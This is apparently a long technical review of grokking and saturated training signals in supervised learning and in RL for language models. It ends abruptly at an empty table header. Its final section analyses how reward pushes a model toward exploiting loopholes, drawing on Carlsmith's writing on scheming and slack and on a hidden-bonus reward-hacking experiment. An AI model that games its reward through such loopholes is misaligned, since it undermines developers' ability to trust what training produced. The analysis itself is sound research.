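With this change, a transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100 percent test accuracy within 400 steps and skipped the initial phase of overfitting. Training included no penalty, so the useful part of the change must have come from the primary objective.

In this account, weight decay helps because it shrinks the weights along the same direction in which the loss scales them up. This keeps the logits below the cutoff, and once the two effects balance, the rest of the gradient can improve the solution. Hidajat and colleagues give a similar explanation, in which weight decay restores a gradient from which the network then learns which inputs matter.

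The result from Truong and colleagues in the previous section is hard to reconcile with this. They held the norm fixed after memorisation, which should also prevent the scaling, but their networks did not grok. The timing may explain the difference. The perpendicular optimizer works from the first step, while the logits are still small, whereas Truong and colleagues fixed the norm at the high value it had reached by memorisation, when little of the loss gradient was left.

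### Rounding errors that move the network

Rounding can also change the weights. When the gradient for the right answer rounds to zero, it no longer balances the tiny gradients that remain for the wrong answers. Liu and colleagues show that this imbalance shifts the average weight of the output layer and the average of the features that feed into it. Each shift enlarges the other, so both grow exponentially.

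Eventually the margin of some example falls back below the cutoff, and its gradient returns. Adam divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, which is tiny by then. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the resulting step was typically about 50 times larger than the previous one, and the loss jumped back to the level of random guessing. These jumps are the slingshots that Thilak et al. reported. When Liu and colleagues computed only the logits and the loss in double precision, the slingshots disappeared.

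Slingshots do not reliably help a network generalise. In Liu and colleagues' modular division run, test accuracy rose with each slingshot. But in Barron and colleagues' run on a² + b² modulo 97, a single spike cut test accuracy from 61 to 23 percent when the loss was calculated the standard way. When the loss was calculated accurately, test accuracy followed the same path to 61 percent and then rose to 85. Barron and colleagues suggest that slingshots help when a normalization layer before the output makes the logits insensitive to the norm of the earlier weights. A larger norm then only makes later updates smaller relative to the weights, like an accidental cut in the learning rate.

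Adam is also why cross-entropy alone can cause grokking in far fewer than 10^100 steps. It divides each update by the recent gradient size, so the steps stay large even as the gradient shrinks exponentially, until the gradient falls below a stabilising constant in Adam's formula, usually 10^(−8). Barron and colleagues show that with weight decay the margins then level off near log(10^8), or about 18.4, but they found that without it the margins kept rising.

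### A loss that stays above zero until the network learns the rule

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, study a model in which the primary objective is the only force and the mathematics is simple enough to follow throughout. The task is to predict a label y, which is +1 or −1. Each input contains one core feature, equal to εy, which always reveals the label but is weak because ε is small. It also contains d nuisance features, which are random numbers unrelated to the label. The model's prediction is

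uv(εy) + w·z,

where u and v are two weights on the core feature, and w holds the weights on the nuisance features z. Training minimises half the average squared error over n examples. Write c for the product εuv, so that the core feature contributes cy to the prediction. The ideal solution has c = 1 and w = 0.

One setting in the paper has 400 examples, 360 nuisance features and ε = 0.01. At first c is small, and the model fits the training labels almost entirely with the nuisance weights. These 360 adjustable weights can fit 400 arbitrary labels rather well, accounting for about 90 percent of the variation. The paper's formulas give a training accuracy of about 99.9 percent at this stage. Test accuracy stays close to 50 percent because the nuisance features don't help predict the labels of new examples.

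The squared error has not vanished, however. The nuisance weights cannot account for the remaining 10 percent of the variation, which leaves a loss of about 0.05, a tenth of its value for a model that always predicts zero. The only way to remove it is to use the core feature. Without weight decay, c then grows approximately as

dc/dt = 2ε(1 − d/n)(1 − c)c.

Growth in c is slow at first because its rate is multiplied by c, and slow overall because ε is small. As c rises, the nuisance weights shrink in proportion to 1 − c. In this setting the model reaches 95 percent test accuracy when c is about 0.83. Starting from c = 0.01, the formula gives a delay of about 3,100 units of time.

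The delay is longer when less loss remains after the early fit. The remaining loss is (1 − d/n)/2, and the typical time scale is 1/(2ε(1 − d/n)). With 395 nuisance features instead of 360, the remaining loss falls from 0.05 to about 0.006, and the time scale grows from 500 to 4,000. As d approaches n, generalisation also needs some extra time because the nuisance weights grow larger and interfere more with the predictions.

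Weight decay can prevent grokking here altogether. It stops the growth of c at

1 − λ/(ε(1 − d/n)),

or at zero if this is negative. With ε = 0.01, a decay of 0.001 gives exactly zero, and Gning and Dohmatob confirmed in simulation that the model never generalises. With ε = 0.1 the same decay does no serious harm, and the model groks.

Weight decay favours the nuisance fit, which fails on new data, because its norm is smaller. Since ε is 0.01, a core contribution of 1 requires uv = 100. The squared norm is smallest at u = v = 10, where it is 200, while the nuisance fit has a squared norm of about 9. Only the remaining loss of 0.05 drives the network towards the core solution, and if λ is too large, the penalty outweighs it.

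### Why this does not contradict the results on zero loss

Boursier and colleagues remark that, to their knowledge, grokking without weight decay can occur in classification but not in regression, where the network predicts numbers and trains on squared error. Gning and Dohmatob seem to contradict this directly, since they observe grokking with squared error and no weight decay (λ = 0).

The two papers study different kinds of saturation. In the theory by Boursier and colleagues, the loss is already at its minimum when the slow phase begins, so the weights would stay where they are without a penalty. In the model by Gning and Dohmatob, training accuracy levels off early while the squared error is still well above zero. They count this as grokking because they measure accuracy. Under a stricter standard, which requires the training loss to have already reached its minimum, the late change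 is ordinary unfinished training.

The same model shows what happens when the loss really does reach zero. If there are more nuisance features than examples, the nuisance weights can fit every label exactly. The core feature then gets no gradient from the loss, and c changes only through weight decay:

dc/dt = −2λc.

Without decay, c keeps its small value. With decay, c shrinks toward zero and test accuracy ends at 50 percent, which is chance level. Gning and Dohmatob derive this case informally, not as a theorem. The norms again explain why c shrinks. With 800 nuisance features, 400 examples and ε = 0.01, the nuisance fit has a squared norm of about 1, compared with 200 for the core feature. A much stronger core feature could have the smaller norm instead.

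This agrees with Kim, who finds that in linear models only weight decay pulls the weights back along directions that leave the training predictions unchanged. Several other teams have reported grokking with squared error and no regularization, mostly in shallow networks. Prieto and colleagues attribute these cases to squared error penalizing outputs that overshoot their target, so the network cannot keep lowering the loss by scaling up its logits. They add that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalize in the same settings.

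### Drift from noise

A network at zero loss can also move because its gradients are noisy. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each step's gradient from a small random batch of examples, and some training setups add noise on purpose. The noise pushes the network off the zero-loss manifold and the gradient pulls it back, but the two don't cancel exactly, so the network drifts slowly along the manifold.

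Guy Blanc and colleagues analysed this drift in 2020 for label noise, in which each step adds a small random error to the target. A model with two weights shows how it works. The model predicts uv, and the target is 1, so the zero-loss manifold is the curve uv = 1. Let e be the error at a given step, including the noise. The updates are

u ← u − ηev and v ← v − ηeu.

Squaring and subtracting gives an exact rule for the imbalance between the weights:

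u² − v² ← (1 − η²e²)(u² − v²).

Without noise, the error e goes to zero and the imbalance stops changing, but with noise, e² stays near the noise variance and the imbalance keeps shrinking until u and v have equal size. If the model starts at u = 4 and v = 0.25, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a noise variance of 0.25, the imbalance halves about every 28,000 steps. The weights drift toward (1, 1), even though the model fits the true target equally well at both points.

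The drift in this example minimises u² + v², so weight decay would lead to the same solution. In general, though, label noise minimises the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the weights, averaged over the training examples. This quantity measures how much the outputs change when the weights change slightly. At zero squared error, it equals the trace of the loss's matrix of second derivatives, a common measure of how sharply the loss curves upward around a solution. Label noise therefore moves the network toward flat solutions, which need not have a small norm.

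Zhiyuan Li, Tianhao Wang and Sanjeev Arora developed a general theory of such drift in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* The drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps, compared with 1/(ηλ) for weight decay, and the quantity it reduces depends on how the gradient noise is distributed. Boursier and colleagues cite later work proving that the drift leads to sparse solutions in a simple type of linear network.

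For noise to keep a network changing, it also has to persist after the network fits the training data. If a network fits every example exactly under squared error, each example's gradient is zero, so randomly sampling batches produces no noise. Label noise persists because the targets keep changing. Power and colleagues found that noisy updates helped, which is consistent with noise-driven drift, but they did not design their experiments to isolate it.

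### Late collapse after grokking

Continued training can also undo grokking. Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around a million steps and then fell to about 50 percent, while training accuracy stayed perfect and the norm kept growing. They call this anti-grokking. It differs from the ungrokking found by Varma, Shah and colleagues because the training set stays the same and there is no weight decay.

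A follow-up, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026), reports a similar decline in a small transformer trained on modular addition. The transformer's average test accuracy fell from 97 percent in the grokking phase to 68 percent afterwards. The paper describes the collapse as a return to chance, which overstates it, since chance is 10 percent for ten digits and about 1 percent for the addition task.

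A small weight decay of 0.01 softened the collapse in the digit network, where test accuracy dipped slightly after its peak and then stayed on a long plateau. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, also report a decline in a larger language-model-style transformer trained with a weight decay of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.0001. The time scale 1/(ηλ) for that run was 10 million steps, but training lasted only 1.5 million, so the decay had little time to act. In the digit network with decay, the same time scale was 200,000 steps, a fiftieth of its training run.

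Prakash and Martin detect the collapse without test data by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix and comparing the result with the prediction of random-matrix theory. Outliers that remain after shuffling come from unusually large individual weights. In the digit network, they found none before or during grokking. During the collapse, the first layer had an average of 7.5 outliers without weight decay and 2 with it. Some first-layer weights also resembled individual digits, and the network classified almost any random noise as a 5. Replacing one of the outlying components with a random one weakened this bias. Replacing most of the others either made little difference or lowered test accuracy further, so the outliers are more useful for detecting the collapse than for explaining it.

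The cause of the collapse is still unknown. Softmax collapse cannot explain it in the digit network, which trained in double precision on squared error, a loss with no softmax. The weights could have kept moving because of the random batches of 200 images, a small remaining loss, or the AdamW optimizer, which can turn very small gradients into sizeable steps.

### Sorting the cases

If training accuracy has levelled off but the loss is still above zero, the remaining loss can be enough to drive grokking without regularization. Once the loss reaches zero, the weights keep changing only if there is a penalty, noise or a numerical effect.

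| Case | What had levelled off | Force still acting | Where it led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately computed cross-entropy, no decay | Training accuracy | Primary objective | Larger margins for a given norm |
| Fewer nuisance features than examples, no decay | Training accuracy | Primary objective | The core feature |
| Squared error at zero, with decay | Training accuracy and loss | Explicit penalty | A smaller norm, whether or not it generalises |
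| Label noise after an exact fit | Accuracy and loss on the true labels | Noise | Flatter solutions |
| Slingshots | Training accuracy and computed loss | Rounding errors, amplified by Adam | Sometimes better, sometimes worse |
| Late collapse on digits, no decay | Training accuracy | Unknown | A few very large weights and worse test accuracy |

An experimenter can separate these forces by removing them one at a time. Full-batch training removes sampling noise, computing the loss accurately removes rounding effects, and setting λ to zero removes the penalty. Any remaining movement comes from the primary objective and how the optimizer rescales it. The simulations by Gning and Dohmatob at λ = 0 meet all three conditions and use plain gradient flow, which makes them the clearest case of grokking without regularization. The digit experiment has batch noise and uses AdamW, so a full-batch version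 with plain gradient descent would show whether its collapse depends on either.

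## What remains of the training signal when reward saturates

In reinforcement learning, the reward gradient averaged over every answer a model might give shrinks as the model improves but doesn't quite reach zero, much like the gradient of cross-entropy. But each training step uses only a small sample of answers. When the model nearly always succeeds, most samples produce a reward gradient of exactly zero, as squared error does when a model fits its targets exactly.

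### From rewards to advantages

Policy-gradient methods raise the average reward J by changing the probabilities of sampled answers. For one prompt, the gradient is

∇J = E[(r − b)∇log π(y)],

where E is the average over the answers y that the model might produce, π(y) is the probability of an answer, r is its reward and b is a baseline. The update makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if its reward is below. Any b that does not depend on y gives the same average gradient, but a good choice removes a lot of noise. With b = 0, a model whose answers all earned a reward of 1 would still move toward whichever answers it happened to sample, and would wander at random.

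Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a standard method for training language models on problems with checkable answers. It takes its baseline from the model's own performance. For each prompt it samples a group of answers, and answer i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

with both statistics computed over the rewards in that group. This advantage replaces r − b in the gradient.

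Take a group of eight in which right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, and let q be the share that earn the reward. The mean is q. The squared deviations add up to 8q(1 − q)² + 8(1 − q)q², which simplifies to 8q(1 − q), so the sample standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). Dividing 1 − q by this gives the advantage of a rewarded answer:

A = √(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

The advantage of a success is 1.87 when the success rate q is 0.2, 0.70 when it is 0.64 and 0.35 when it is 7/8, so it shrinks as successes become more common. (A group of eight cannot contain exactly 20 or 64 percent successes, so the first two values fall between those for neighbouring counts.) The advantage of a failure is −√(7q/(8(1 − q))), which grows in magnitude as successes become more common. A lone failure among seven successes gets about −2.5, which exactly balances the seven successes at about 0.35 each.

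### When every answer earns the reward

If all eight answers earn the reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) The reward has no influence on the update, whatever methods the answers used. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason GRPO stalls on problems that a model almost always solves.

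Noam Razin and colleagues proved in 2023, before GRPO was introduced, that the expected policy gradient for a prompt vanishes when the reward hardly varies across the model's answers, even if the average reward is far below the maximum. Eight failures give the same zero update as eight successes, although the failing model still has room to improve. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) describes a run that seems to have become stuck this way. The model's accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, fell from 60.8 to 0.2 percent within 400 steps and never recovered. Around that time, most updates had no variation in reward.

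A model with a single weight z and success probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) illustrates how the signal fades. Averaging the eight terms of the policy gradient gives a push on z of √(7q(1 − q)/8), where q is the fraction of successes in the group. A group with one failure produces a push of 0.31, about two thirds of the 0.47 from an evenly split group. A rare failure therefore still has a large effect, and the signal fades mainly because fewer groups contain a failure.

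| Success probability p | Groups of eight with mixed rewards | Average push on z |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | 0.024 |
| 0.999 | 0.8% | 0.0025 |

When success is nearly perfect, the average push on z is about 2.5e^(−z). Cross-entropy pushes on the margin in the same way, up to a constant, so z, like the margin, grows like the logarithm of training time.

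A flat reward curve does not show how much of this signal is left. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends checking whether rewards still vary within each group. If they do while the average stays at a ceiling, the run has saturated in the ordinary way. If the rewards within each group became identical early, the signal disappeared before the model had learned what it could.

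The leftover reward signal also affects how a model divides its answers between two behaviours that both earn full reward. Suppose it produces behaviour A with probability a, behaviour B with probability b, and failures with probability f. Under the plain policy gradient, the logit of A rises at rate af and the logit of B at rate bf, so the gap between them changes at rate (a − b)f. As long as some failures remain, the reward strengthens whichever behaviour is already more common, and the effect shrinks along with the failures. This would push a model slightly further toward the intended solution if it usually gives that solution, or toward the exploit if it usually exploits.

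This narrowing also lowers entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin et al., 2026) shows that many policy-gradient algorithms reduce entropy as a side effect of training. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) finds that updates with positive advantages usually lower entropy and updates with negative advantages usually raise it. In GRPO, the decreases outweigh the increases because models are more confident in their rewarded answers and those answers dominate the change. *STARE* (Luo, Sun et al., 2026) describes a self-reinforcing loop in which lower entropy makes unusual words rarer in the samples, leaving fewer updates that could raise entropy again.

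### Where the other pressures point

Once the reward gradient is zero, the remaining terms in the update determine how the weights change. Reinforcement learning for language models commonly uses weight decay, a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, each of which pulls toward a different target.

Weight decay on all the weights pulls them toward zero, as in the grokking experiments. If developers instead freeze the original weights and train an adapter, a small set of added weights, the same setting pulls the model back toward its starting point. In the most common design, the adapted weight matrix is W₀ + BA, where W₀ is frozen and training changes only B and A. Decay multiplies B and A by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it multiplies their product by (1 − ηλ)² and moves the adapted matrix toward W₀.

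A KL penalty also points toward the starting model, but it acts on the probabilities of answers instead of on the weights. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If training maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀, the best possible policy is proportional to

π₀(y)e^(r(y)/β).

With β at a typical 0.001, the exponential factor all but eliminates wrong answers. But it is the same for answers with equal reward, so the policy keeps those answers in the same proportions as the starting model. If training has made one of two fully rewarded behaviours more common than it was at the start, the KL penalty pushes it back down. Developers use the penalty partly to limit exploits, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites earlier evidence that exploits appear when the penalty is weak.

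An entropy bonus rewards variety. By itself, it raises the logits of words that are rarer than average in their context and lowers the logits of common ones. With a bonus of α times the entropy of whole answers, the best policy is proportional to e^(r(y)/α), so all answers with the same reward are equally likely. The bonus therefore favours the kinds of answer that can be written in the most ways. For a maths problem whose reward depends only on the final number, nearly all the texts that earn full reward are unreadable.

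None of these three terms contains the reward, so they can affect it only indirectly. Yu and colleagues compared six training methods and found that the level of entropy did not predict accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet the larger of the two models trained with it still solved 71 percent of MATH500. Even a term with a small coefficient can have a large effect, because if the policy gradient stays at zero for long enough, an Adam-type optimizer scales up the gradient of the remaining loss terms.

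### Training on a single problem

The closest parallel to grokking in this kind of training comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small open model, on one word problem about the wind pressure on a sail. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and they sampled eight answers per copy, for 1,024 answers per step.

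The correct answer to the problem is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.7, but the answer key had 12.8. Before training, 58 percent of the model's answers were already 12.7 and 6 percent were 12.8, so it mainly had to learn to give the rounding in the answer key.

Training on this single problem raised the MATH500 score from 36.0 to 72.8 percent and the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6 to 35.0 percent. Training on 1,209 problems gave only slightly higher scores, 73.6 and 35.9 percent.

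Accuracy on the training problem approached 100 percent before step 100, but the benchmark average rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different training problem, one from geometry, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this post-saturation generalization.

The answers to the training problem also kept changing. After about 1,400 steps, shortly after entropy began to rise, they turned into long stretches of multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, while the answers to test problems stayed readable. The gibberish still earned full reward because the scorer checked only the final answer, so the model's behaviour changed drastically while its reward stayed at the maximum. An entropy bonus should do this to any part of an answer that doesn't affect the reward.

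With larger training sets, the order of saturation reverses. In the run on 1,209 problems, test scores stopped improving around step 1,000, while training accuracy had not levelled off by step 2,000. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports the same pattern for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the 7,500-problem MATH training set. After the fifth pass through the data, the reward signal was still active and training success climbed from 68.7 to 77.1 percent, but the score on the new problems in MATH500 stayed near 72.

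### Is this grokking?

To test whether the late improvement they observed was a form of grokking, Wang and colleagues removed terms from the loss and compared the results.

| Terms used in training | Best MATH500 score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.8 |
| Weight decay and KL penalty | 39.0 |
| Entropy bonus | 63.4 |
| Policy loss | 71.8 |
| Policy loss and weight decay | 71.4 |
| Policy loss, weight decay and KL penalty | 70.8 |
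| Policy loss, weight decay, KL penalty and entropy bonus | 74.8 |
| Policy loss and entropy bonus | 75.6 |

The score without training is 39.8 here, not 36.0, mostly because the training software stores the model at a different numerical precision. With 500 test problems, the sampling error on each score is about 2 points, so the three runs between 70.8 and 71.8 are effectively tied. The policy loss alone accounts for most of the improvement, while weight decay and the KL penalty produce no improvement without it. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy gradient drives the effect and that this distinguishes the effect from grokking.

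That conclusion is right about the total gain but less convincing about the part that came after training accuracy had saturated. The weight-decay comparison could hardly have come out differently, because the decay was so weak. With a learning rate of 10^(−6) and a decay coefficient of 0.01, the time scale 1/(ηλ) was 100 million updates, while the run lasted 16,000 (2,000 steps of eight updates each). If the decay acted directly on the weights, as in AdamW, it shrank them by about 0.016 percent. In the transformers that Truong and colleagues studied, the norm had to fall by more than half before grokking began. The comparison therefore cannot show what an effective amount of weight decay would have done.

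The entropy bonus matters more after saturation. Of the 17.4 points gained on the six-benchmark average, 3.4 came after step 100. When Wang and colleagues trained without the entropy bonus, the average improved little after about step 150, and overall the bonus added 2.3 points. Sampling answers at a higher temperature, which also makes them more varied, added another 0.8. About two thirds of the late gain therefore seems to have depended on a regularizer, though this estimate compares the best checkpoints of separate runs.

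In an appendix, Wang and colleagues explain why the policy loss kept producing a gradient after reward saturated. The entropy bonus makes the answers more varied, which causes an occasional mistake, and a mistake in a group of correct answers gets a large negative advantage. If 99.5 percent of answers are right, training accuracy would look perfect on a graph, but about five of the 128 groups in each step would still contain a failure. They confirmed that the policy gradient stayed above zero after step 100.

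The entropy bonus kept changing a solution that already earned full reward, and the policy loss corrected the changes that led to wrong answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training problem constrained exploration by ruling out changes that broke a known solution. The bonus alone could not have produced the late gains, since training with only the bonus soon reduced the model to random output and a test score of zero.

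If Hidajat and colleagues are right that weight decay restores the loss gradient in ordinary grokking, the late phase of the one-problem experiment resembles grokking more closely than Wang and colleagues say, with an entropy bonus taking the place of weight decay. But the entropy bonus does not favour small weights, so the late gains are not evidence that reinforcement learning drifts toward simpler solutions.

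### What the model had learned

Much of the improvement had little to do with mathematical skill. At first, only 60 percent of the model's MATH500 responses gave an answer in the required format. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the model on the same problem but rewarded only the format. The MATH500 score rose to 65.4 percent, about four fifths of the full gain, and the six-benchmark average rose to 29.2, about two thirds. They suspect that training with the entropy bonus alone raised the MATH500 score to 63.4 for the same reason. Formatting probably doesn't explain all of the late improvement, since scores on several benchmarks kept rising after the share of properly formatted answers had levelled off.

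Prompting can achieve some of this too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who criticise the weak baselines in several papers of this kind, argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat putting worked examples in the prompt. Training on one problem does beat it, though sometimes only narrowly. When Wang and colleagues put the sail problem and a model-written solution in the prompt of the 7-billion-parameter version, it scored 75.4 percent on MATH500 without any training. It scored 79.2 percent after training on the problem.

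The choice of model and benchmark also matters. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest of more than half of MATH500 questions exactly when given the first 60 percent. The benchmark was probably in its training data. *Spurious Rewards* reports that even random rewards help Qwen-Math models. Chandak and colleagues quote figures in which random rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, and training on one example raised it by 24.4. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right. It also never saturates, because some answers in nearly every group earn it and others do not, so the policy loss keeps moving the weights indefinitely. The large effect of the policy loss in the ablation is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the content of the reward. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct,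 from another model family, training on the sail problem raised the six-benchmark average by only 1.5 points.

### Later experiments on saturated problems

The closest follow-up is *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* by Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026). They trained several models on eight problems each, with answers sampled in groups of eight, using a KL penalty but no entropy bonus. They counted the reward as saturated once it reached 99 percent of its highest value in the run. The table gives their results for training on mathematics.

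| Model | Update at which reward saturated | MATH500 gain before | Best further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 |

The paper's definition rules out negative values in the last column, so the figure for Llama may come from mismatched checkpoints. Small late gains would be expected if post-saturation generalization depends on an entropy bonus. But these runs lasted only 496 updates, as many as Wang and colleagues made in 62 steps, so they may have ended too early to show such generalization. The pattern was also less clear outside mathematics. On a puzzle task, a larger Llama model gained 10.1 points before its reward saturated at update 29 and up to 7.1 points afterwards.

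The Llama model in the table reached a state similar to the one where grokking experiments start. It reached full reward on its eight problems faster than the Qwen models, and many of its correct answers came after reasoning that did not support them, which Rahman and colleagues take as a sign of memorisation. Nothing like grokking followed in the remaining 441 updates. Weight decay could hardly have caused it, because at their learning rate of 10^(−6) even a coefficient of 1 would have shrunk the weights by only 0.05 percent over the whole run.

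Kim and colleagues restored the training signal without a regularizer. They sampled 128 answers from a small reasoning model for each problem in the MATH training set. On 2,147 problems, between one and seven of the answers were wrong. Ordinary training on these problems raised the model's average score on five benchmarks from 40.6 to 40.7 percent. They then cut short a rare wrong answer to each problem, at a point from which the model would still reach the right answer about half the time, and trained the model to continue from there. This raised the average to 44.5 percent, slightly higher than the average after training on the same number of new medium-difficulty problems.

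*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) similarly adds constructed wrong answers to groups that would otherwise be unanimous. Both methods keep the problems the model had already nearly mastered, and the policy loss becomes useful again because the groups contain failures. These methods control where the failures occur, so the model practices recovering from its own mistakes, whereas an entropy bonus pushes it toward variety in general.

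## Whether exploiting a loophole requires unclaimed reward

When every answer in a group earns full reward, the policy loss is zero, whether the answers solve the task or exploit a loophole. The mathematics therefore supports the view that reward can push a model into a loophole only while the model can still earn more. However, this remaining reward is easy to overlook, and the model may also be able to earn it without the exploit.

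### Headroom and slack

Slack is a property of the training process, whereas headroom depends on a model and its tasks. *On “slack” in training (Section 1.5 of “Scheming AIs”)* (Carlsmith, 2023) contrasts training that relentlessly pushes models toward maximum reward with training that allows them to earn less. The less slack there is, the stronger the reason to expect that training will not produce a kind of model that would earn less than the maximum.

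Low slack favours behaviour that earns the maximum reward, but it does not determine which behaviour a model learns when several earn that maximum. Carlsmith gives the example of a model rewarded for collecting gold coins in environments where coins are the only gold objects. A model that pursues gold things in general earns as much reward there as one that pursues coins, however intense the training. To separate the two, developers would have to add situations where the goals conflict, such as one where gold cupcakes are easier to get than gold coins.

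Carlsmith leans toward less slack because it gives developers more confidence about what kind of model they will get. The opposite view is that slack might protect against bad rewards, for example by letting a model stay honest even if human raters sometimes reward manipulation. Carlsmith regards this as close to wishful thinking, since room to depart from maximum reward does not make a departure toward honesty likely. He does allow that honesty might be a simpler or more natural policy. Less slack has a drawback when the exploit earns the most reward, because training will then tend to find it.

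He says that he cannot define slack much more precisely, but a small model of training gives one way to measure it.

### When the exploit pays more

Suppose a softmax policy chooses between two behaviours, an exploit with probability p and the intended solution with probability 1 − p. The exploit earns δ more. Under the plain policy gradient, the logit of each behaviour changes at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. The average is δp above what the intended solution earns, so the exploit's logit rises at rate δp(1 − p) and the other logit falls at the same rate. The log-odds of the exploit therefore grow at rate

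2δp(1 − p).

This rate is never negative, so for any δ above zero the exploit eventually dominates if training follows the average gradient for long enough. The model's headroom is δ(1 − p), so the rate is also 2p times the headroom. A large headroom has little effect while the exploit is rare, because the policy seldom samples it.

Starting from probability p₀, the time the exploit needs to reach half of all answers is

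[1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 log((1 − p₀)/p₀)] / (2δ),

or roughly 1/(2δp₀) when p₀ is small. Time here means the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

| Starting probability of the exploit | δ = 1 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.6 | 66 | 660 |
| 1% | 54 | 540 | 5,400 |
| 0.1% | 510 | 5,100 | 51,000 |

In this model, if a run lasts 1,000 units and starts with the exploit at 1 percent, the exploit stays in the minority when δ is below about 0.05, so differences below this threshold are within the run's slack. Longer training lowers the threshold, which fits Carlsmith's suggestion that developers might reduce slack by training longer and on more data.

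In real training, honest attempts at a task sometimes fail, so δ is the exploit's average reward minus the average reward of an honest attempt. This difference usually shrinks as the model gets better at the task. Suppose the exploit starts at 1 percent of answers, and δ starts at 0.4 and decays exponentially. With a time constant of 100, the exploit levels off at about 4 percent. If the model learns the task half as fast, so that the time constant is 200, the exploit ends at about 98 percent.

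*Physics of RL*, a forum post, studies a similar race involving reward-seeking, a model's habit of reasoning about how to obtain reward. The same mathematics could describe an exploit. Each answer uses either this reasoning or task-specific skills, and both kinds of answer improve with training. Which kind dominates at saturation depends on how common the reasoning is at the start, how much more reward it earns, and how quickly each kind improves. The post warns against taking the details seriously, and nobody has yet fitted the mathematical model to real training runs.

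### Small bonuses under group normalization

The rate 2δp(1 − p) assumes that the size of a reward difference matters. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can remove the effect of size entirely. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with groups of two, only the sign of the difference remains.

In a group of eight, suppose seven answers earn 1 and an exploit earns 1.001. The exploit gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35 each, exactly as if the exploit had earned 2. Now suppose one of the seven fails and earns 0. The failure accounts for nearly all the variation in the group, and the exploit's advantage exceeds that of an ordinary success by only about 0.003. A tiny bonus therefore counts for very little while the model still fails often, and it counts fully once failures disappear. (The bonus still has to be well above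 the small constant in the denominator.)

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the same amplification for noisy rewards, where small accidental differences between answers grow to the size of real ones. Removing the division improved performance in that setting. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), which trains a model to recommend items, a suggestion that matched the choice of one person out of 40 could earn the same advantage as one that matched the choices of all 40. One such run diverged after about 850 steps, but another remained stable once training controlled the length of the recommended lists.

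Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) comes close to testing this directly. The company trained a billion-parameter model to write short texts under rules such as a fixed number of sentences. The reward combined a visible score for following the rules with a hidden bonus for using a particular word the prompt never mentioned. Prime Intellect varied how hard the visible score was to earn.

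| Visible score | Steps until half the answers earned the bonus |
|---|---|
| Near zero and out of reach | 38 |
| At its maximum from the start (one easy rule) | 47 |
| At its maximum from the start (any one rule is enough) | 51 |
| Rising from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Rising from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The model learned to collect the bonus faster when the visible score had saturated than when it could still improve. To someone watching only the visible score, the model's behaviour would have changed after the curve had flattened at its maximum, much as in grokking. But the total reward had not saturated, because the hidden bonus was still left to gain. Prime Intellect explains the timing as competition between the two rewards for a limited training signal. Group normalization would have the same effect, because the bonus becomes the only source of variation once the visible score stops varying.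 The table seems to rest on one run per setting, so the difference between 47 and 51 steps means little.

Prime Intellect also varied how common the bonus word was before training. A word that appeared in 7.8 percent of the untrained model's answers took 11 steps to reach 50 percent, and one that appeared in 0.3 percent took 45. A word that started at 0.16 percent had reached 48 percent by step 100 and was still rising. The company concludes that no level of rarity is safe, which agrees with the softmax model as long as the policy samples the exploit at all.

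### When both pay the same

The previous section showed that in a tie, the more common behaviour gains relative to the other at a rate of f times the difference in their probabilities, where f is the share of failures. The movement therefore slows as f shrinks.

The total shift can still be large. Suppose a model starts out giving the intended solution in 60 percent of its answers, using an exploit in 20 percent and failing in 20 percent. Integrating the rates gives the following path.

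| Failures | Intended solution | Exploit | Approximate time |
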